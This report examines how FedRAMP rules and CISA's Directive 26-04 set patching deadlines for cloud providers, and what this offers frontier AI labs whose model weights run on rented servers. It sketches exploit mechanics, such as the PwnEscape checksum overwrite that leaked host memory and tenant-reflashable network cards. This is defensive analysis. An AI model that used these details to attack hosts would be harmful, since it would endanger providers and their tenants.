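# Regulated customers' leverage over cloud providers' patching deadlines, and what it offers frontier AI labs

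## Who patches the hypervisor and firmware under a rented AI system

Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, rent much of their computing power from cloud providers. Some providers are general-purpose clouds such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Others are "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which labs train and run models. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), a test of neoclouds for the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among their current customers.

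A rented server comes with software that the customer does not control. When someone finds a security flaw in that software, the customer has to wait for the provider to install the patch. US federal agencies and banks depend on cloud providers in the same way, but rules give them some say over how long the provider can take. Contract terms or new laws might give AI labs a comparable say.

### The layers of a rented server

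Cloud providers rent out servers as virtual machines or as bare metal. A virtual machine is a share of a physical server that behaves like a complete computer. Bare metal is a whole physical server with no provider hypervisor between the customer's software and the hardware.

The customer's own software is the top layer of a virtual machine. For a lab, this includes the code that trains or runs a model and the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to copy the model. This software runs on the guest operating system, which the customer sees as its computer's operating system. The hypervisor, the next layer down, is software that divides one physical server into separate virtual machines and keeps them apart. It works with a host operating system, which runs the physical machine. In KVM, the virtualisation technology built into Linux, the two are hard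 to separate because the hypervisor is part of the host's kernel, the core of its operating system.

Firmware is the low-level software beneath all of this, stored in hardware such as processors, GPUs, network cards and server management controllers. A management controller is a small separate computer on the main board that lets the provider monitor, restart and reinstall the server remotely.

| Layer | Who patches it under a virtual machine | Who patches it under bare metal |
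|---|---|---|
| Customer software | Lab | Lab |
| Guest operating system | Lab | No guest layer; the lab patches the server's only operating system, sometimes from an image the provider supplies |
| Hypervisor | Provider | None, unless the lab installs its own |
| Host operating system | Provider | The lab's operating system takes its place |
| Processor and GPU firmware | Provider | Provider, in most cases |
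| Network-card firmware | Provider | Provider |
| Management controller | Provider | Provider |

Providers call this division of labour "shared responsibility". Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS is responsible for everything from the host operating system and virtualisation layer down to the building, while the customer patches the guest operating system and its applications. AWS's duties include patching the infrastructure, but the model sets no time limit for it. Under Crusoe's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the neocloud is responsible for the hardware, the hypervisor and setting up bare-metal machines.

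Bare metal moves the line downwards without removing it. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes how this works on the company's own servers. A separate controller card checks the start-up firmware, the management controller's firmware and all other system firmware before the main processors may start. While the server runs, a security chip blocks those processors from changing firmware, even when a bare-metal customer has full control of them. AWS has good reason for the lock, since a customer who could rewrite firmware could leave something behind for the next tenant. But the same lock prevents a careful customer from installing an urgent firmware fix. (Some low-level code is an exception: the operating system or a driver loads it into a chip at start-up, and whoever maintains that software can update it.)

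Not every provider locks its hardware this well. Many AI clouds use Nvidia's BlueField cards, which are network cards with their own processors, memory and Linux system. Nanos and colleagues point out that the cards trust the server's administrator by default, and in a bare-metal cloud that is often the tenant. A tenant with that access can install a complete new system on the card, and wiping the server's disk afterwards does not remove it. They found at least one server in this state after checking only a handful of providers. This kind of firmware access is a security hole, so a lab cannot sensibly ask for it to do its own patching.

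A lab that rents whole machines may still be running on the provider's hypervisor. CoreWeave, a large neocloud, uses bare metal, but its competitors Nebius and Crusoe keep a hypervisor even on GPU servers that they do not split between customers, because it makes storage management and network isolation easier, according to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*. CoreWeave runs the hardware and also supplies the operating-system images and drivers, but its documentation warns that publishing a new driver or image does not by itself change the machines a customer is already using. A provider can therefore have a fix that is not yet running under the lab's model, and the lab may be responsible for part of the delay.

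### Why a lower-layer flaw reaches the weights

Each layer relies on the one beneath it. A lab can encrypt stored weights and restrict its own staff's access to them, but the server has to hold them in usable form while the model runs. An attacker who controls the host can normally read the memory of the virtual machines on it. Gaining that control from inside a virtual machine is called *virtual machine escape*. *Breaking Isolation* (2025), a study of hypervisor exploits, lists data theft and takeover of the cloud infrastructure among the possible results of an escape. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud vulnerabilities, calls the hypervisor a single point of failure because one escape can spread to every virtual machine on the same server. Some processors can encrypt a virtual machine's memory to protect it from the host, but this protection depends on the processor's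 hardware and firmware.

No change inside a guest virtual machine could fix PwnEscape, for example, a Linux flaw that researchers at the security company pwn.ai disclosed in October 2026. A guest can send the host an unfinished network packet and leave it to calculate the checksum, a number used to detect transmission errors. Paulos Yibelo found that a guest could make the host write this number over the header's recorded length after the host had already checked the header. A 20-byte header then passed for a 60-byte one. Because the packet held only 28 bytes, the host copied 32 bytes of neighbouring memory into its outgoing traffic. A follow-up exploit ran code with full administrator rights on the host, as iTnews reported in *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*.

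In the demonstration, Yibelo ran Firecracker, Amazon's open-source virtual machine software, without the restrictions that production systems are meant to add. AWS said its EC2 servers were not affected. But Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reported that Vercel, a web-hosting company, had confirmed a leak of host memory on its production systems. The article reported no known malicious use at the time.

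Bare metal protects a lab from this route because the server has no provider hypervisor and no other customers on it. Nanos and colleagues cite the weakness of shared machines as a reason frontier labs use bare metal and generally give the operator only read access to their systems. The lab is still exposed through firmware, management controllers and shared networks. When Nanos and colleagues tested 25 providers between April and July 2026, they found management networks that tenants could reach and misconfigured network keys that let one customer see other customers' machines.

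### Mitigation, remediation and the time available

Remediation removes a vulnerability, usually by installing a patch. Mitigation reduces the risk while the vulnerability remains, for example by blocking access to it. Hosting companies did both after PwnEscape. Clubic reports that Netcup began restarting its servers to install the corrected kernel and that Hetzner put a temporary filter in place.

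Operators sometimes have to rely on a mitigation because no patch is available yet. The Januscape flaw, made public on 6 July 2026, let a guest crash its host through nested virtualisation, the running of one virtual machine inside another. Five days later, *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026), a post for the Linux distributor Ubuntu, listed the fix as pending for all seven affected Ubuntu releases. Until it arrived, operators could switch nested virtualisation off, but this meant stopping their virtual machines and breaking any work that needed the feature. A workaround can be as disruptive as a patch. For a later KVM flaw on AMD processors, which let a guest read and change other virtual machines' memory, both required restarting the host, according to Root.cz's *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD*.

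How disruptive patching is depends on the provider's engineering. AWS says it replaces its hypervisor in place, while it is running, with almost no effect on customers. An operator of ordinary Linux hosts may have to move or interrupt its customers' workloads, which gives it a reason to postpone patching.

Postponing patches is becoming riskier. Publishing a patch helps attackers too, because they can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, warned in June that AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" between a patch's release and its exploitation, but its announcement gives no figures. Nanos and colleagues looked for AI's effect in the number of published vulnerabilities and mostly did not find it, though members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with AI, did report significantly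 more than before. Those counts measure how many flaws become public, not how quickly attackers use them, so they cannot settle whether AI is shortening that time. The same tests showed that most neoclouds patch on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. Even without AI, an attacker with a working exploit in the first week would have weeks to use it.

### Four kinds of leverage

A customer that wants its provider to patch faster may have any of four things, and they are worth very different amounts.

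The least a customer can get is information about patching. In a bulletin on Linux kernel flaws, AWS (2026) told users of SageMaker, its machine-learning service, that jobs launched after 20 May would run on a patched kernel, and that it would begin patching most existing resources once patches were available. Customers learned what was happening and whether they had to act, but had no say over the date. Selected parties can learn of a vulnerability earlier under an embargo, an agreed period in which they keep it secret while they prepare fixes. Nvidia runs an embargo programme, and Nanos and colleagues urge neoclouds to join it.

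Influence is the ability to make a provider want to act. When providers were slow to respond to their findings, Nanos and colleagues told the providers' customers and investors, and by their own account this always worked, though not always quickly. One provider fixed a serious leak within a week, while another needed repeated reminders over a few months to fix a flaw that let one tenant run code in another's system. A lab with a very large order presumably has more influence than a team of testers, but a provider with no obligation to meet a deadline still decides when to patch.

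A contractual right turns the date into an obligation, as government practice shows. CISA's June announcement accompanied Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets patching deadlines for federal agencies. Lawyers at Covington explain on their blog Inside Privacy that the directive binds an agency's contractors only if their contracts require it. CISA therefore told agencies to review those contracts for changes they might need.

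Finally, there may be a regulator that can compel the provider. FedRAMP is the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies. Six days after the directive, FedRAMP (2026) announced that its new rules on detecting and responding to vulnerabilities would become mandatory by 7 December 2026. The rules apply to providers without each agency having to negotiate, but the regulator decides how hard to press providers, and the customer cannot make it act.

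### The six parts of an enforceable deadline

A remediation deadline is the longest time a provider may take to fix or reduce a vulnerability, counted from a defined event. A promise of "prompt" patching, or of patching "in line with industry practice", gives a customer little to enforce. An enforceable deadline has to settle six points.

1. Which flaws it covers. CISA's directive sorts them by four facts: whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue (CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited), whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether it gives them total control. A hypervisor that only its own tenants can reach might count as unexposed under a test of this kind, although anyone with a credit card may be able to become a tenant. Severity scores are no safer. The Linux kernel's vulnerability team rated PwnEscape 9.3, or critical,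 while Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE gave it 8.8, one grade lower, so a clause limited to "critical" flaws would depend on whose score it used.

2. What starts the clock. Linux developers accepted the PwnEscape fix on 8 October and merged it into the main code on 14 October, according to Cybernews' *"New class" of Linux kernel flaws puts cloud at risk*. Ubuntu and SUSE were still working on their packages at the end of the month. Each event gives a different deadline, and all of them may come too late. Amazon saw an attempt to exploit flaws in the web language PHP four days before their public disclosure, during the embargo, as TechRadar reported in *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*.

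3. How long it runs. The directive's fixed periods range from 3 to 60 days, with some low-risk flaws left until the next major upgrade. Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, notes that the three-day limit applies to exposed, already exploited flaws that attackers can automate and that give full control.

4. Which exceptions stop or extend it. Under the directive an agency can change its deadline by reducing the exposure, for instance by taking a system off the internet. Applied to a cloud provider, a rule like this could let a temporary filter postpone the patch, which is reasonable if the filter works and someone checks it. A lab that refuses a restart in the middle of a training run would also need an exception, or the provider would be in breach through its customer's choice.

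5. What proves compliance. A customer can test some of this from its own side: the SemiAnalysis audit tool caught outdated network-card firmware at one provider. To learn how providers manage firmware across their fleets, however, Nanos and colleagues had to interview the providers and their customers. For the hypervisor and most firmware, a lab would need records from the provider, an outside auditor, or signed reports from the hardware about the versions it is running.

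6. What follows a breach. An earlier CISA directive made agencies report on exploited vulnerabilities but did not penalise those that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek. A contract can attach a fee reduction, damages or a right to leave, and a certifying body can withdraw its certificate. Fee reductions suit a service outage better than stolen weights, which no later patch can bring back.

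## The patching deadlines FedRAMP sets for cloud providers

FedRAMP gives certified cloud providers a fixed time to deal with vulnerabilities in their services, including those in layers that the customer cannot patch. When FedRAMP announced new deadlines in June 2026, most services certified under its long-standing "Rev5" system still relied on monthly scans and had 30 days to deal with the most serious flaws. From 7 December they must follow the Vulnerability Detection and Response (VDR) rules, whose shortest deadline is 12 hours. But providers can often meet the new deadlines without installing a patch, so patching times will fall by less than the deadlines do.

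### The older rule: 30, 90 and 180 days

FedRAMP's *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)* sets out the older deadlines, which require providers to remediate critical and high risks within 30 days of discovery, moderate risks within 90 days and low risks within 180 days. The programme now keeps the document only for reference during the changeover.

Providers often discover vulnerabilities through scans, in which software checks machines for known vulnerabilities. If a provider scans once a month and has no other way of learning about a vulnerability, one published the day after a scan could be almost 60 days old when the 30-day deadline arrives.

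The plan of action is a running list of open weaknesses and how the provider intends to address each. At certification, it must include everything the outside assessor found. After that, the provider doesn't have to add a scan finding until it is past due, so an agency that relies on the list learns of the finding only after the patching deadline has passed.

Providers can also ask for a deviation from the normal rule:

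- A *risk adjustment* lowers the scanner's severity rating because other protections make an attack less likely or less harmful.
- A *false positive* is a finding for a vulnerability that the system does not actually have.
- An *operational requirement* is a flaw that the provider cannot remove, often because the system would stop working as intended or because the supplier does not plan to fix it.

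The agency's authorising official, who accepts the system's risk on the agency's behalf, must approve any deviation that the assessor did not validate before certification. The official can refuse, which gives the customer some direct leverage. FedRAMP also does not approve an operational requirement for any high-severity vulnerability, though the provider may mitigate the risk.

### Waiting for a supplier's patch

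Different terms apply when the provider is waiting for a supplier to release a patch for its product, which FedRAMP calls a *vendor dependency*. The provider can claim one without approval. If the risk is high, the provider has 30 days to reduce it to moderate using compensating controls, which are other protections that make up for the missing patch. It must also ask the supplier about the patch at least once a month and keep evidence, such as emails. The vulnerability stays on the list as an open risk.

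This rule matters for firmware because cloud providers buy much of their hardware from other companies. A provider can move a flawed management controller onto an isolated network, but it cannot write new firmware if another company owns the code. The fix may have to pass from the firmware's author to the server maker before it reaches the provider. GPU firmware has to come from the chip's maker.

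FedRAMP sets no limit on how long the supplier may take to release a patch, because it certifies the provider and has no similar power over the supplier. A serious firmware flaw could therefore remain unpatched for a year while the provider complied with the rule. A provider that writes its own hypervisor can't blame a supplier for delays in patching it.

### CISA's Directive 26-04

The pressure for shorter deadlines came from CISA, which issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 to civilian federal agencies on 10 June 2026. Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reprints the text. The directive replaced a 2019 directive on internet-accessible systems and the 2021 directive that created the KEV catalogue. According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), an explainer from a security software company, the 2021 directive set deadlines of 14 days for recent vulnerabilities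 in the catalogue and six months for older ones, regardless of the machine they were on.

Deadlines now depend on the directive's four facts: exposure, KEV status, automation and control. CISA publishes the last three for every catalogued vulnerability, and agencies determine exposure for each machine. A machine counts as exposed if unauthenticated or untrusted people can reach it over a public network. An attack counts as automatable only if an attacker can automate every step. The control an attacker gains is either total or partial, and partial control includes limited leaks of information and attacks that only crash a system. A flaw like Januscape, which let a guest crash its host, would therefore count as partial, while an escape that let the attacker run code on the host would count as total.

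The four answers can combine in 16 ways, which Tenable groups into five tiers.

| Deadline | Where it applies, according to Tenable |
|---|---|
| 3 days, with forensic triage | Vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue that give total control |
| 3 days | Some other high-risk combinations, such as an exposed machine with an automatable flaw that gives total control but is not in the catalogue |
| 14 days | Most other KEV vulnerabilities and several high-risk ones outside the catalogue |
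| 60 days | Lower-risk combinations, such as an unexposed machine with an automatable flaw that gives partial control |
| Next major upgrade | Vulnerabilities for which none of the four risk factors is present |

On this account, a machine can fall under the strictest tier without being exposed, which matters for hypervisors because they usually sit behind other systems. The tier is meant to be narrow. When CISA tried the method at one large agency, only 1% of vulnerability instances needed action within three days, and over 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

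Forensic triage is a quick investigation of whether an attacker has already broken in. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA advises agencies to collect evidence from memory before applying critical patches, because switching off the machine destroys that evidence. Agencies should do both within 24 hours of the KEV listing and finish a report within 72 hours. An agency cannot collect memory from a cloud provider's host, so the provider would have to do this work for a hypervisor flaw.

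The patching period starts when CISA adds the vulnerability to the catalogue, or when the agency finds it on a machine and records it in the federal monitoring dashboard, whichever comes first. An agency is unlikely to find a flaw in a provider's hypervisor by itself, so in practice the start of the period for that layer depends on CISA listing the flaw or the provider telling the agency about it.

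To apply the directive to a certified cloud service, an agency has to work through FedRAMP. If the service is uncertified, the agency must deal with the provider directly, ensure that the provider's infrastructure meets the same requirements, and document any deviations. An agency renting GPUs from an uncertified neocloud would therefore have to negotiate for itself, much as an AI lab does.

The directive has a gap that affects firmware. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that CISA's guidance does not address vulnerabilities that have no patch. An agency can sometimes get more time by taking the machine off the internet, but a cloud provider cannot do this with hosts that exist to serve customers over the internet.

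### How the VDR rules set a deadline

Before the directive, FedRAMP planned to make its new rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. FedRAMP then moved the mandatory date forward by about six months. The grace period now ends on 7 March 2027, and after that a provider that does not follow the rules loses its certification. In a post for the vendor Knox Systems, Lunato and Hughes say that for most providers this is the largest operational change to continuous monitoring since FedRAMP began.

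FedRAMP sets the deadlines in *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026). Its companion rules, *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026; "the VER rules"), explain how a provider works out which deadline applies. The provider must make three judgements about each vulnerability.

FedRAMP (2026) starts with the harm that an attack would do to federal agencies, rated on a scale from N0 to N5. At N0, an attack is extremely unlikely to harm any agency. N1 and N2 cover minimal and narrow effects, and N3 means a disruptive effect on one agency. N4 means either a debilitating effect on one agency or a disruptive effect on several, and N5 means a debilitating effect on more than one. It defines an effect as debilitating if it interrupts the service for most users or compromises the confidentiality or integrity of most federal customer data. A provider that does not know the effect should assume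 it is debilitating.

The scale measures only harm to agencies. A flaw that put a commercial customer's model weights at risk but no federal data could receive N0, however valuable the weights. An AI lab using the same provider would benefit from these deadlines only where it shared infrastructure with agencies or the provider chose to patch everything at the same speed.

Next, the provider decides whether the vulnerability is likely to be exploitable in its own service. FedRAMP says most flaws found by scanners are not likely to be exploitable in practice. It does not prescribe a method for deciding, but it warns that reckless or deliberate misjudgements will count against a provider's certification. The provider must also assume that attackers can automate an attack unless it has evidence to the contrary, which is stricter than the directive's case-by-case test.

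Finally, the provider decides whether the vulnerability is internet-reachable, meaning that something sent from the public internet could trigger it. FedRAMP then sets the deadline according to the provider's certification class. These are the periods for Classes C and D:

| Impact rating | Class C: likely exploitable, reachable | Class C: likely exploitable, not reachable | Class C: not likely exploitable | Class D: likely exploitable, reachable | Class D: likely exploitable, not reachable | Class D: not likely exploitable |
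|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days | 12 hours | 1 day | 8 days |
| N4 | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days | 2 days | 8 days | 32 days |
| N3 | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days | 8 days | 16 days | 64 days |
| N2 | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days | 24 days | 96 days | 192 days |

Classes A and B have longer periods. At N5, they allow 4 days for a likely exploitable flaw that is reachable, 8 days if it is not reachable, and 32 days for a flaw that is not likely exploitable. Vulnerabilities rated below N2 have no fixed period, and providers deal with them during routine work as they see fit.

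The provider itself decides whether a flaw is internet-reachable and whether it is likely exploitable. For the worst flaws, the decision about exploitability changes the deadline most. In Class D, deciding that an N5 flaw is not internet-reachable extends the deadline from 12 hours to a day, while deciding that it is not likely exploitable extends it to 8 days.

FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) records that Classes A to D replace the old labels of low, moderate and high, which rated services by how much harm a security failure could do. Mondaq's *Leveling Up*, an article about a FedRAMP proposal on incident reporting, matches low to Class B, moderate to Class C and high to Class D. Class A is a lighter entry level. These matches are only approximate. Schellman, an assessment firm, notes that the final rules contain no explicit table of equivalents.

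FedRAMP also cautions that a class describes how much assurance a provider gives, not how secure its service is. Some providers with excellent security choose Class A or B to keep their government prices close to their commercial ones. Their customers may get fast patching, but the deadlines that apply are the longer ones FedRAMP sets for those classes.

### When the clock starts

The VDR periods start when the provider finishes evaluating a vulnerability, so the total time depends on how long the evaluation takes. Under the VER rules, providers should evaluate a vulnerability within 2 days of detecting it for Class D, 5 days for Class C, 7 days for Class B and 14 days for Class A.

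For a reachable, likely exploitable N5 flaw, this adds up to 2.5 days from detection in Class D, which is close to the directive's 3-day limit, and 7 days in Class C, which is more than twice that limit.

This casts some doubt on FedRAMP's claim that providers who follow its new rules will meet the directive's timelines. The claim is better supported for flaws in the KEV catalogue, because FedRAMP tells providers in the VDR rules to use CISA's due dates. But according to Tenable, the directive also sets a three-day limit for some flaws outside the catalogue, and a Class C provider that used all its allotted time would miss it. FedRAMP says CISA has confirmed that the rules meet or exceed its expectations, so CISA apparently accepts the difference. FedRAMP also stresses that the periods are maximums and that providers should work much faster.

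FedRAMP also sets timetables for detecting vulnerabilities. Class D providers should check a representative sample of similar machines every day, and Class C providers every 3 days. Full checks of the parts of a service that are likely to *drift*, or depart from their intended state, should happen every 7 days in Class D and every 14 days in Class C. Both classes should fully check the parts that are unlikely to drift every month.

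Firmware that customers and operating systems cannot change could plausibly fall into the monthly group. But unchanged firmware can still become dangerous when someone discovers an existing flaw. The daily sample helps only if the provider's tools can read firmware versions. Providers also have a general duty to find vulnerabilities promptly, using sources such as threat intelligence and supply-chain monitoring. A provider that ignored a supplier's warning until the next monthly check would therefore have trouble defending the delay.

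### What counts as meeting the deadline

A provider can meet a VDR deadline either by remediating the vulnerability or by mitigating it enough to lower its impact rating. For example, reducing an N5 vulnerability to N4 within 12 hours meets the first Class D deadline, and the vulnerability then moves to the N4 row of the table.

If a flaw in a hypervisor threatens several agencies whose virtual machines share hosts, the provider might move the machines so that a successful attack could reach only one agency. If that separation held, the flaw's rating would fall from N5 to N4, although every host would still be vulnerable. The provider might instead switch off the faulty feature, as operators could do with nested virtualisation during Januscape, which could lower the rating much further in a single step.

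It is unclear how long a provider can delay the actual patch, because FedRAMP counts the periods "from evaluation" but does not specify whether each reduction in the rating starts a new evaluation and a new clock. If it does, a provider with a reachable, likely exploitable N5 flaw could use the four periods one after another, giving it about 34 days to get below N2 in Class D and 70 days in Class C. If every period runs from the original evaluation, the limits are 24 days and 48 days. On either reading, a Class C provider could take longer than the 30 days the older rule allowed for remediation, and once the flaw was rated below N2, there would still be no fixed date for the patch.

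The final cut-off is 192 days. A provider that has not removed the vulnerability or reduced its risk to a negligible level by then must classify it as an *accepted vulnerability* and explain why. FedRAMP recommends that agencies generally review overdue and accepted vulnerabilities only if they are rated above N2. A hypervisor flaw that a provider had reduced to N2 could therefore stay in place with little attention from the customers it affected.

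The new approach still has a sensible basis, because attackers can strike within days and a good filter installed in 12 hours may protect customers better than a patch installed on day 29. The approach also suits firmware, for which there may be no patch. The VDR and VER rules contain no vendor-dependency exception, so a provider waiting for a supplier still has to lower the rating on time or report the vulnerability as overdue and explain the delay. However, customers can no longer be certain when the flaw will be gone.

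The KEV catalogue restores some of that certainty. Under the VDR rules, providers should remediate a KEV vulnerability by its due date even if they have fully mitigated it. This goes further than CISA's directive, which allows mitigation to satisfy the three-day limit in the forensic-triage tier. The VDR rules use "should" for both the KEV due dates and the main timeframes, which leaves room for exceptions.

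### Whether an attack by another tenant is "internet-reachable"

To escape from a virtual machine, an attacker first needs access to one, which they might get by renting it or by breaking into another customer's. The harmful input then passes from the virtual machine to the hypervisor without crossing the internet at that step.

FedRAMP's definition is broad enough to make this a close question. It covers any flaw that "a payload originating from a source on the public internet" might trigger, even if the vulnerable machine has no internet connection. FedRAMP gives the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website and the website passes them to a private database. Another example is Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used logging tool, which attackers could trigger by sending text that ended up in systems deep inside a network.

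A virtual machine escape resembles these cases because the attacker uploads the exploit from the internet and the hypervisor eventually processes its output. If anyone can rent a machine, the attacker does not have to break into anything first. The definition also includes machines that take action "triggered by internet activity", which seems to describe a hypervisor that responds to a remotely controlled guest.

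But a provider could argue that an escape differs from SQL injection, in which the database receives the text that the attacker sent. In an escape, the attacker's program runs inside the guest and creates new input there, such as PwnEscape's malformed network packet. The provider could say that this input comes from the guest, which is inside the cloud and not on the public internet. The argument is stronger for a service open only to government customers, because an outsider would first have to compromise one of their machines.

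The broader reading fits FedRAMP's purpose better, because FedRAMP chose "reachable" over "accessible" to catch indirect attacks. But none of its examples involves a hostile tenant, and the provider makes the initial decision. The directive's similar test of public exposure covers access by "untrusted" people as well as unauthenticated ones. That wording may fit a hostile tenant more easily, since a stranger with a paid account is authenticated but hardly trusted.

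The choice also affects which flaws agencies are told about. Class C providers should treat a reachable, likely exploitable flaw rated N4 or N5 as a reportable incident until they have reduced it to N3. If the flaw is not reachable but is rated N5, they can choose whether to treat it as an incident. Class D providers should treat both kinds of flaw as incidents.

### A hypervisor escape under each rule

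In a hypothetical case, a researcher publishes a way to escape from a widely used hypervisor. An attacker can automate the exploit and gain total control of the host. A cloud provider runs several agencies' virtual machines on the affected hosts and detects the flaw on the day of publication. It rates the flaw N5 and likely exploitable.

| Rule | Clock starts | Deadline if the flaw counts as reachable or exposed | Deadline if it does not |
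|---|---|---|---|
| Older FedRAMP rule | Discovery | 30 days | 30 days |
| Directive 26-04, before KEV listing | Agency records the flaw | 3 days | Probably 14 days or more |
| Directive 26-04, after KEV listing | CISA lists the flaw, unless the agency recorded it earlier | 3 days, with forensic triage | 3 days, with forensic triage |
| VDR rules, Class C | Evaluation, due within 5 days of detection | 2 days (up to 7 from detection) | 4 days (up to 9 from detection) |
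| VDR rules, Class D | Evaluation, due within 2 days of detection | 12 hours (up to 2.5 days from detection) | 1 day (up to 3 days from detection) |

The older rule requires the provider to install an available patch within 30 days. If the hypervisor's supplier has not released one, the provider must reduce the risk to moderate within 30 days and then keep asking for the patch.

In Class D, the provider must act much sooner, but moving the agencies to unaffected hosts or blocking the attack could meet the first deadline. Twelve hours is very little time to patch a large fleet, so many providers would probably start with one of these measures. Whether the flaw counts as reachable changes the total time from detection by only half a day in Class D and two days in Class C.

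A KEV listing makes a bigger difference. Before the listing, the provider can lower the flaw's rating and leave the patch for later, but afterward it should remove the flaw by CISA's date. But CISA only lists vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited, so this firmer deadline applies only after somebody has been attacked. That could be too late for an AI lab trying to prevent a single theft of model weights.

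### Whether the rules reach hypervisors and firmware

Under the older system, patching deadlines helped only with flaws that scans found. FedRAMP required an independent assessor to scan "operating systems/infrastructure, web applications, and databases" once a year. The requirement didn't name hypervisors, which count as infrastructure, or firmware, which might. A provider could scan every operating system in its fleet and still know little about which firmware versions its network cards and management controllers were running.

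The VDR rules cover more because they apply to a service's information resources, which FedRAMP defines to include hardware as well as software. They also list penetration testing, bug bounties and supply-chain monitoring among the ways to find flaws. Firmware is therefore within their scope even if an ordinary scanner cannot detect it. However, the rules do not require a specific firmware test, and they let providers check samples of effectively identical machines. A sample can miss an outdated card if machines that look identical have received different updates.

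CISA's catalogue already includes flaws in both layers. CISA added flaws in VMware's ESXi hypervisor in March 2025 and one in AMI's management-controller firmware in June 2025. According to Tenable's account of the directive, agencies would have three days to act if CISA listed similar flaws today and judged that they gave attackers total control. FedRAMP providers also should not put new machines into service with a vulnerability in the catalogue, which matters for servers that arrive from the factory with old firmware.

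ESXi and AMI's firmware are commercial products that many companies use, so their flaws receive public CVE numbers, which both the catalogue and the directive depend on. A cloud provider that finds a flaw in a hypervisor it wrote for its own use may fix it without requesting a CVE number, in which case CISA's deadlines would not apply. The VDR rules would still apply, because FedRAMP extended them to flaws without CVE numbers, but the agency would have to rely on the provider to find, rate and report the flaw.

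## How FedRAMP deadlines are enforced and whether they are met

FedRAMP can revoke a service's certification if the provider does not follow its rules, but it is unlikely to do so over a single late patch. Most of its patching deadlines are recommendations, and a provider that misses one mainly has to explain why. CISA's emergency directives set firmer dates, but each covers only particular flaws. The compliance figures FedRAMP has published measure whether providers answer its emails, not how quickly they patch.

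### The older escalation steps

Under FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Performance Management Guide* (2023), a provider that fell behind could face four steps:

1. *Detailed finding review*: the provider had to report the cause of the problem and how it would fix it.
2. *Corrective action plan*: the system's owner had to find the root cause and sign a formal plan with dates.
3. *Suspension*: the service lost its approval until the provider fixed the problem.
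4. *Revocation*: the service lost its approval permanently, and the provider could only apply again from the beginning.

Before acting, FedRAMP normally announced what it intended to do and let the provider argue against it. A provider that had made a good-faith effort could also ask for more time.

The guide set minimum responses to particular failures, including late patches.

| Failure | Minimum response |
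|---|---|
| Five or more high-impact vulnerabilities open for over 30 days | Detailed finding review |
| Five or more high-impact vulnerabilities open for over 60 days | Corrective action plan |
| Ten or more moderate-impact vulnerabilities open for over 90 days | Detailed finding review |
| Ten or more moderate-impact vulnerabilities open for over 120 days | Corrective action plan |
| Late response to a CISA emergency directive | Corrective action plan |
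| Annual assessment delivered late | Corrective action plan |

FedRAMP counted unique vulnerabilities, so a hypervisor flaw would probably count once even if it affected every host. A provider with fewer than four other serious flaws overdue could leave that flaw unpatched for months without reaching the threshold, but a provider that delivered its annual assessment a day late went straight to a corrective action plan. FedRAMP could go beyond these minimum responses but did not have to.

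FedRAMP had to follow these minimums only for services approved by its Joint Authorization Board, which vetted some services for the whole government. For services approved by individual agencies, FedRAMP only recommended a similar process, and each agency could choose its own triggers. Each agency also had to review the provider's monthly reports itself, even if it had adopted the service after another agency approved it.

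The FedRAMP Marketplace, a public list of services, showed when centrally approved services were suspended, but it did not show finding reviews or corrective action plans. Even after a revocation, an agency could keep using the service unless its own authorising official withdrew permission.

FedRAMP abolished the plan of action, the running list of open weaknesses, because providers "mostly used" it to accept weaknesses for long periods, according to its *What's Changing in 2026*. FedRAMP gives no figures and was arguing for a replacement, but it was also criticising a system it had run for years.

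### The new timetable and what has changed since June

The 2026 timetable has fewer steps. During the grace period for the VDR and VER rules, from 7 December 2026 to 7 March 2027, FedRAMP will let a provider that is not ready keep its certification under a corrective action plan, and it will notify all agencies. After that, it will revoke the certification of a provider that is still not ready.

FedRAMP has kept to these dates so far. The version of the rules that FedRAMP updated on 13 October still contained both. Its other changes since June have mostly given it, and sometimes the public, more information about providers:

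- In July, FedRAMP's *Emergency Test* (2026) asked every provider to confirm that it would adopt the rules by 7 December.
- On 17 July, FedRAMP began to show corrective action plans on the Marketplace. It also added an "In Remediation" status and a history of each service's certification.
- On 10 November, FedRAMP announced that it would use its next test of providers' email inboxes to ask how far they had got with the change.

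FedRAMP was therefore still finding out how ready providers were less than a month before the deadline.

Providers certified under the older Rev5 system cannot avoid the new patching rules by waiting for that system to end. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, but existing ones will remain active until at least the end of 2028. Providers that hold them could therefore have to follow the new rules for almost 22 months after the grace period ends. On 1 December, FedRAMP announced further measures for closing out the remaining Rev5 certifications.

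The threat of revocation clearly applies to a provider that ignores the new rules and keeps running monthly scans, but it is much less clear what happens to a provider that adopts the rules and then patches its hypervisor a week late.

### What "SHOULD" requires

FedRAMP's rules use capitalised words with fixed meanings. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and a provider that breaks one may face corrective action or lose its certification. SHOULD marks a rule that a provider may have valid reasons to ignore in particular circumstances. The provider must first understand and weigh the consequences, and it must explain its decision in its security documentation.

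FedRAMP uses both words in the VDR rules.

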